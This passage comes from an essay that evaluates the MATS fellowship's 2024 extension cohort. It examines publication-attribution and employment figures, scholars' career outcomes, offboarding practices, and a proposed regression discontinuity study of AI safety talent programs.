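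The 78% figure combines "possibly" and "probably" answers, and it is hard to interpret because MATS doesn't report how many people chose each. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 75%. MATS would then be responsible for about 20% of the publications if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", and about 59% if everyone chose "probably".

Alumni also seem to have used the options loosely. MATS quotes one person who had organized two conferences. Asked how MATS had influenced this, they selected "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", but also said that MATS had sped it up by both less than six months and more than six months. These answers can't all be true of one event, though they might be true of different parts of the work.

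Two narrower questions got much lower numbers. On speed, 10% said MATS had accelerated their publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. On quality, 8% said MATS had made it "much higher". These low numbers don't contradict the 78%, because someone who believed the publication wouldn't have existed without MATS had little reason to select these answers.

Dunefsky's record shows why it is difficult to judge what MATS contributed, even for a single paper. Before the transcoder paper, Dunefsky had written another interpretability paper with Arman Cohan, which ICML accepted in 2024. The transcoder team based much of their method for finding circuits on that earlier paper. Dunefsky would very likely have published something in 2024 without MATS, but it is much more doubtful that it would have been about transcoders, with Chlenski and Nanda.

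All of this concerns MATS as a whole. To judge the extension alone, it would be most useful to compare its scholars with those who wanted to continue but couldn't. The LTFF turned down 12 scholars who applied for extension funding in 2024, and MATS could look up what they published afterward. The fund presumably chose the stronger proposals, and 12 people are too few for a precise answer, but they would be a fairer comparison than everyone who left in March. MATS now arranges the funding itself, so later cohorts can't provide the same comparison group, but it could still track the applicants it rejects.

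## Moving from the extension to a job

As the extension was ending, MATS asked scholars what they planned to do next. Of the 16 who answered, about 43% (probably seven people) gave an existing safety organization as their first choice, and about 56% (probably nine) gave it as their second. This category included general engineering and even work on making AI systems more powerful. Some respondents were interested in starting an organization or research group.

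They rated their certainty about these plans at a median of 6.5 out of 10, but the answers fell into two groups, with roughly half from 7 to 10 and the other half from 3 to 6. MATS thought its program might explain some of the doubt, because research managers sometimes helped with career planning but there was no proper process for it.

At least 60% worried that they had too little experience. Top labs often ask for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering, which nobody can gain in four months. At least as many worried about competition for few jobs, or couldn't decide between a PhD and a lab, or between engineering and research roles. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas, a lack of employers outside the San Francisco Bay Area, or unreliable funding. A few wondered whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

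### Where scholars were in December 2024

Eighteen scholars answered the follow-up survey. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid work. The table shows MATS's percentages for what the scholars were doing as numbers of people.

| Situation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
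| Job at an established organization | about 17% | 3 |
| Co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| No paid work | 17% | 3 |

The third row is uncertain. MATS puts 6% of respondents at "technical safety orgs" in the retrospective's summary, but about 17% at "established orgs" in the body. Both can be right if one person had joined a technical safety organization and two had joined other established employers. The table accounts for all 18 people only if it uses the higher figure.

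Ten of the 18 respondents were doing independent research or a PhD, so most did not have a job in the ordinary sense. Independent researchers usually depend on grants, and someone with three months of funding left could still count as working full-time on AI safety, so the 61% figure doesn't measure job security.

### Plans compared with results

MATS could compare plans with results only for people who had answered both surveys. There were at most 16 of them, and MATS describes just a handful of cases.

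One scholar planned to co-found an organization and did so. Two whose first choice was academia entered or continued a PhD. Almost half of the original cohort were students, so these two may have been returning to a PhD, which is much easier than winning a new place. Another scholar got a job at a safety organization and told MATS that this "probably only happened because of MATS". At least one person who had aimed to work at a safety organization was unemployed.

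MATS found nobody who had planned to join a frontier lab and had clearly done so. Several had tried to join one, and at least one of those who wanted such a job was unemployed. One respondent joined a frontier lab, but in a technical role outside safety.

Mentors had been more optimistic: midway through, they thought 23 of the 56 scholars could get a job offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The follow-up was too early, and the numbers too small, to show that they were wrong. If seven scholars had tried to join a lab and each had a one-in-three chance, there would still be about a 6% chance that all seven failed, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06.

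It is also debatable whether scholars should have aimed for the labs. When MATS asked 23 scholars which organizations they wanted at its career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. One commenter on the results suspected that most scholars would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at the evaluator METR or in a new organization. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, replied that the labs' alignment teams do useful work and are good places to learn engineering. He was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations because it is so hard to do well.

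#### What happened later

At least one extension participant, Sara Price, has since joined a frontier lab, Anthropic. Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the retrospective, cited Price as an example of someone hired because of MATS. MATS's *Sara Price* page lists Price as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which has also named Price as a potential mentor for its own fellowship. It isn't clear when Price joined or whether a frontier lab was the plan in July 2024, so this doesn't contradict the retrospective. It does show that a follow-up after four or five months can miss later career moves.

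The Decode Research founder in the survey was presumably Joseph Bloom, who took part in MATS 5.0. Bloom now describes co-founding the organization as a previous role, and MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page lists Bloom as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Founding an organization can evidently lead to a senior post elsewhere within about two years, but Bloom was not a typical applicant, having already maintained the interpretability tool TransformerLens.

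The 2025 MATS alumni survey appears to show that all four respondents from 5.1 worked at frontier labs. But the same column gives 100% for the 18 respondents from 8.1, and 94% of them are also listed as having worked at AI safety organizations. Either the categories overlap heavily or there was a coding error, so these figures are not good evidence that 5.1 scholars reached the labs.

### How far the figures can be trusted

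Three of 18 respondents, or about 17%, were unemployed, but a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 6% to 39%. Even this range assumes that the respondents were a random sample, which they were not.

Without that assumption, the unemployment rate among the 36 people in the cohort could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. It would be 8% (3 people) if all 18 who didn't answer had paid work, and 58% (21 people) if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but MATS's data alone cannot rule them out. The same calculation gives a range of 31% to 81% for the share in full-time AI safety work.

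In its call for the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS reports a higher figure for its alumni as a whole, stating that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 are working in AI safety or security. In January 2026, MATS (2026) put the share of all alumni at about 80%. The change from 61% to 75% does not establish an improvement, nor does the change from 80% to 75% establish a decline.

The retrospective's 61% counts only full-time work. It would be 83% if it included the four people who did some safety-related work, and MATS doesn't specify which definition the 75% uses. The 75% also covers people who never did an extension, counts security work as well as safety work, and includes alumni who have had years to find a position. MATS doesn't explain how it collected the data or how many people it could trace. It would have to look up the 36 scholars from 5.1 separately to learn whether they did better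 after December 2024.

MATS has also claimed that fellows "typically" have their next career step by the end of the extension. It gives no percentage, and it counts "continuing into further research" as a next step, which would cover almost anyone still in the field.

### Preparing to leave

MATS considered the unemployment of three respondents a partial failure of its offboarding, the help it gives scholars as they leave. It named three common causes: scholars had no good backup when their main plan failed, had trouble moving from supervised research to industry, or lacked skills and experience. Its suggestions and the advice from alumni together make a reasonable procedure. The dates below assume the 2024 extension, with a NeurIPS submission on May 22, and are not from MATS.

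| When | What to do | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First half of April | List the countries you can work in, the requirements you don't meet and how long your money will last; go through the list with your research manager | Learning in July that none of your preferred employers can hire you |
| End of April | Write down a first choice, a backup and the date when you will switch | Having nothing to turn to when the first choice fails |
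| From May 23 | Apply for jobs and grants for about a day a week | Months without income after July 25 |
| June | Ask a career coach, or someone who hires for such roles, to criticize the plan and practice interviews with you | Doing good research but failing an industry hiring process |
| July | Agree on a next project with at least one collaborator, and ask your mentor for a reference | Losing feedback and contacts when the program ends |

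A scholar's backup plan should have different requirements from the first choice. If a scholar applies to three frontier labs that all require engineering experience the scholar doesn't have, the applications could all fail for the same reason. Applying for a grant to do independent research would be a better second option, and the scholar can reuse much of the Research Plan in the application. But two of the common worries in the first survey were unstable funding and scarce jobs, so some people will need a third option, such as ordinary engineering work that builds the missing experience.

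Research managers should bring up the first two steps with every scholar. A scholar embarrassed about a weak plan is unlikely to ask for help, and in April everyone is busy with the paper. These conversations would take perhaps an hour per scholar, or 36 hours for the whole cohort.

#### What MATS has adopted

MATS has since adopted several of these measures. According to MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026), senior managers meet a director weekly and "surface scholars and projects at risk". This should help MATS spot problems early, although a fellow whose research is going well but who has no position lined up afterwards might not look at risk.

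MATS lists career advice and application help among the services research managers can provide, and its *Research Manager* (2026) includes planning career trajectories and introducing fellows to experts. Staff who run the extension are now responsible for offboarding, professional-development sessions and tracking outcomes. But in May 2026, MATS mentioned coaching and talent placement only as possible later specializations for a new program manager. MATS doesn't appear to require a written backup plan or set a date by which fellows should start applying for jobs.

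Alumni of 5.1 also wanted mentoring and career coaching to continue after the extension. MATS was unsure this would be worth the cost and preferred to improve the help scholars get before they leave.

Coaching may matter less than the research itself. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Only 13 mentioned one-on-one support from MATS staff. But most respondents worked in AI safety, so the survey can't show what would have helped people who didn't find a job.

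In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators and 39% from job recommendations.

### Whether placements make the field grow

Even a complete and accurate employment rate wouldn't show what MATS had achieved, because some scholars would have found similar work without it. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for better evidence in a 2026 audit of 17 talent programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to search for each program's claims and checked every figure against the original page.

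| What the program had published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the more transparent programs, but she pointed out that 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that motivated would probably have looked for another way into the field, so what looks like the program's effect may be the result of selecting motivated people.

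She argues that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. The scholar who credited MATS with a job offer gave evidence for the first condition, but could hardly know about the second, because only the employer knows who else was in the final round.

The second condition is a serious problem for junior research jobs. Most scholars in 5.1 thought there were more good applicants than posts. If so, an employer who lost one applicant could probably have hired another who was nearly as good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programs in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

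Founders are different because they create positions instead of filling them. A program can also help employers without adding to the number of good candidates. One commenter pointed out that it saves employers work by selecting people. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested that hiring managers could estimate what finding the same person would have cost without the program.

#### Comparing people near the cutoff

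Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. Applicants who just missed the cutoff should be almost as capable as those who just made it, so the program would probably be the cause of a large difference in their later careers. She would check whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on surveys. Programs would need past applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use their scores.

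Kidd objected that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim to be each person's only route there. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them accept people at random. Its most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, which Kidd considers a long time when advanced AI may be only a few years away.

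These are good reasons not to run the randomized trial another commenter had suggested, but they are much weaker against Thomas-Walters's proposal. As she replied, a retrospective comparison doesn't require randomization or make mentors take fellows they didn't choose. It can also test acceleration by comparing how long each group took to find a first role. Older cohorts no longer require a wait either, since 5.1 ended more than two years ago.

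The mentors' role makes the comparison harder, though. For its Summer 2026 cohort, MATS scored about 2,200 applicants and sent roughly the top 600 to mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The useful comparison is between the last people each mentor accepted and those next in line. Comparing applicants just above and below the score cutoff would show little, because even those just above it almost never got a place.

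About 63 people were on the waiting list that year. Suppose MATS compared them with the 63 weakest applicants it admitted, and around 60% of each group ended up in AI safety. The standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 63), or about 9 percentage points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 25 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Pooling three cohorts of that size would lower the detectable difference to about 14 points. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programs for the same reason.

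Another objection is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a program's impact, and that these people are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that they are also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepts that her method measures the benefit to borderline applicants, so it is more useful for deciding whether to fund 70 places instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

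MATS could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was good. To prevent this, one commenter recommended publishing the method and outcome definitions beforehand, and having someone judge the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has evaluated MATS in detail several times but has never released the evaluations. MATS was also working on its own new impact analysis.
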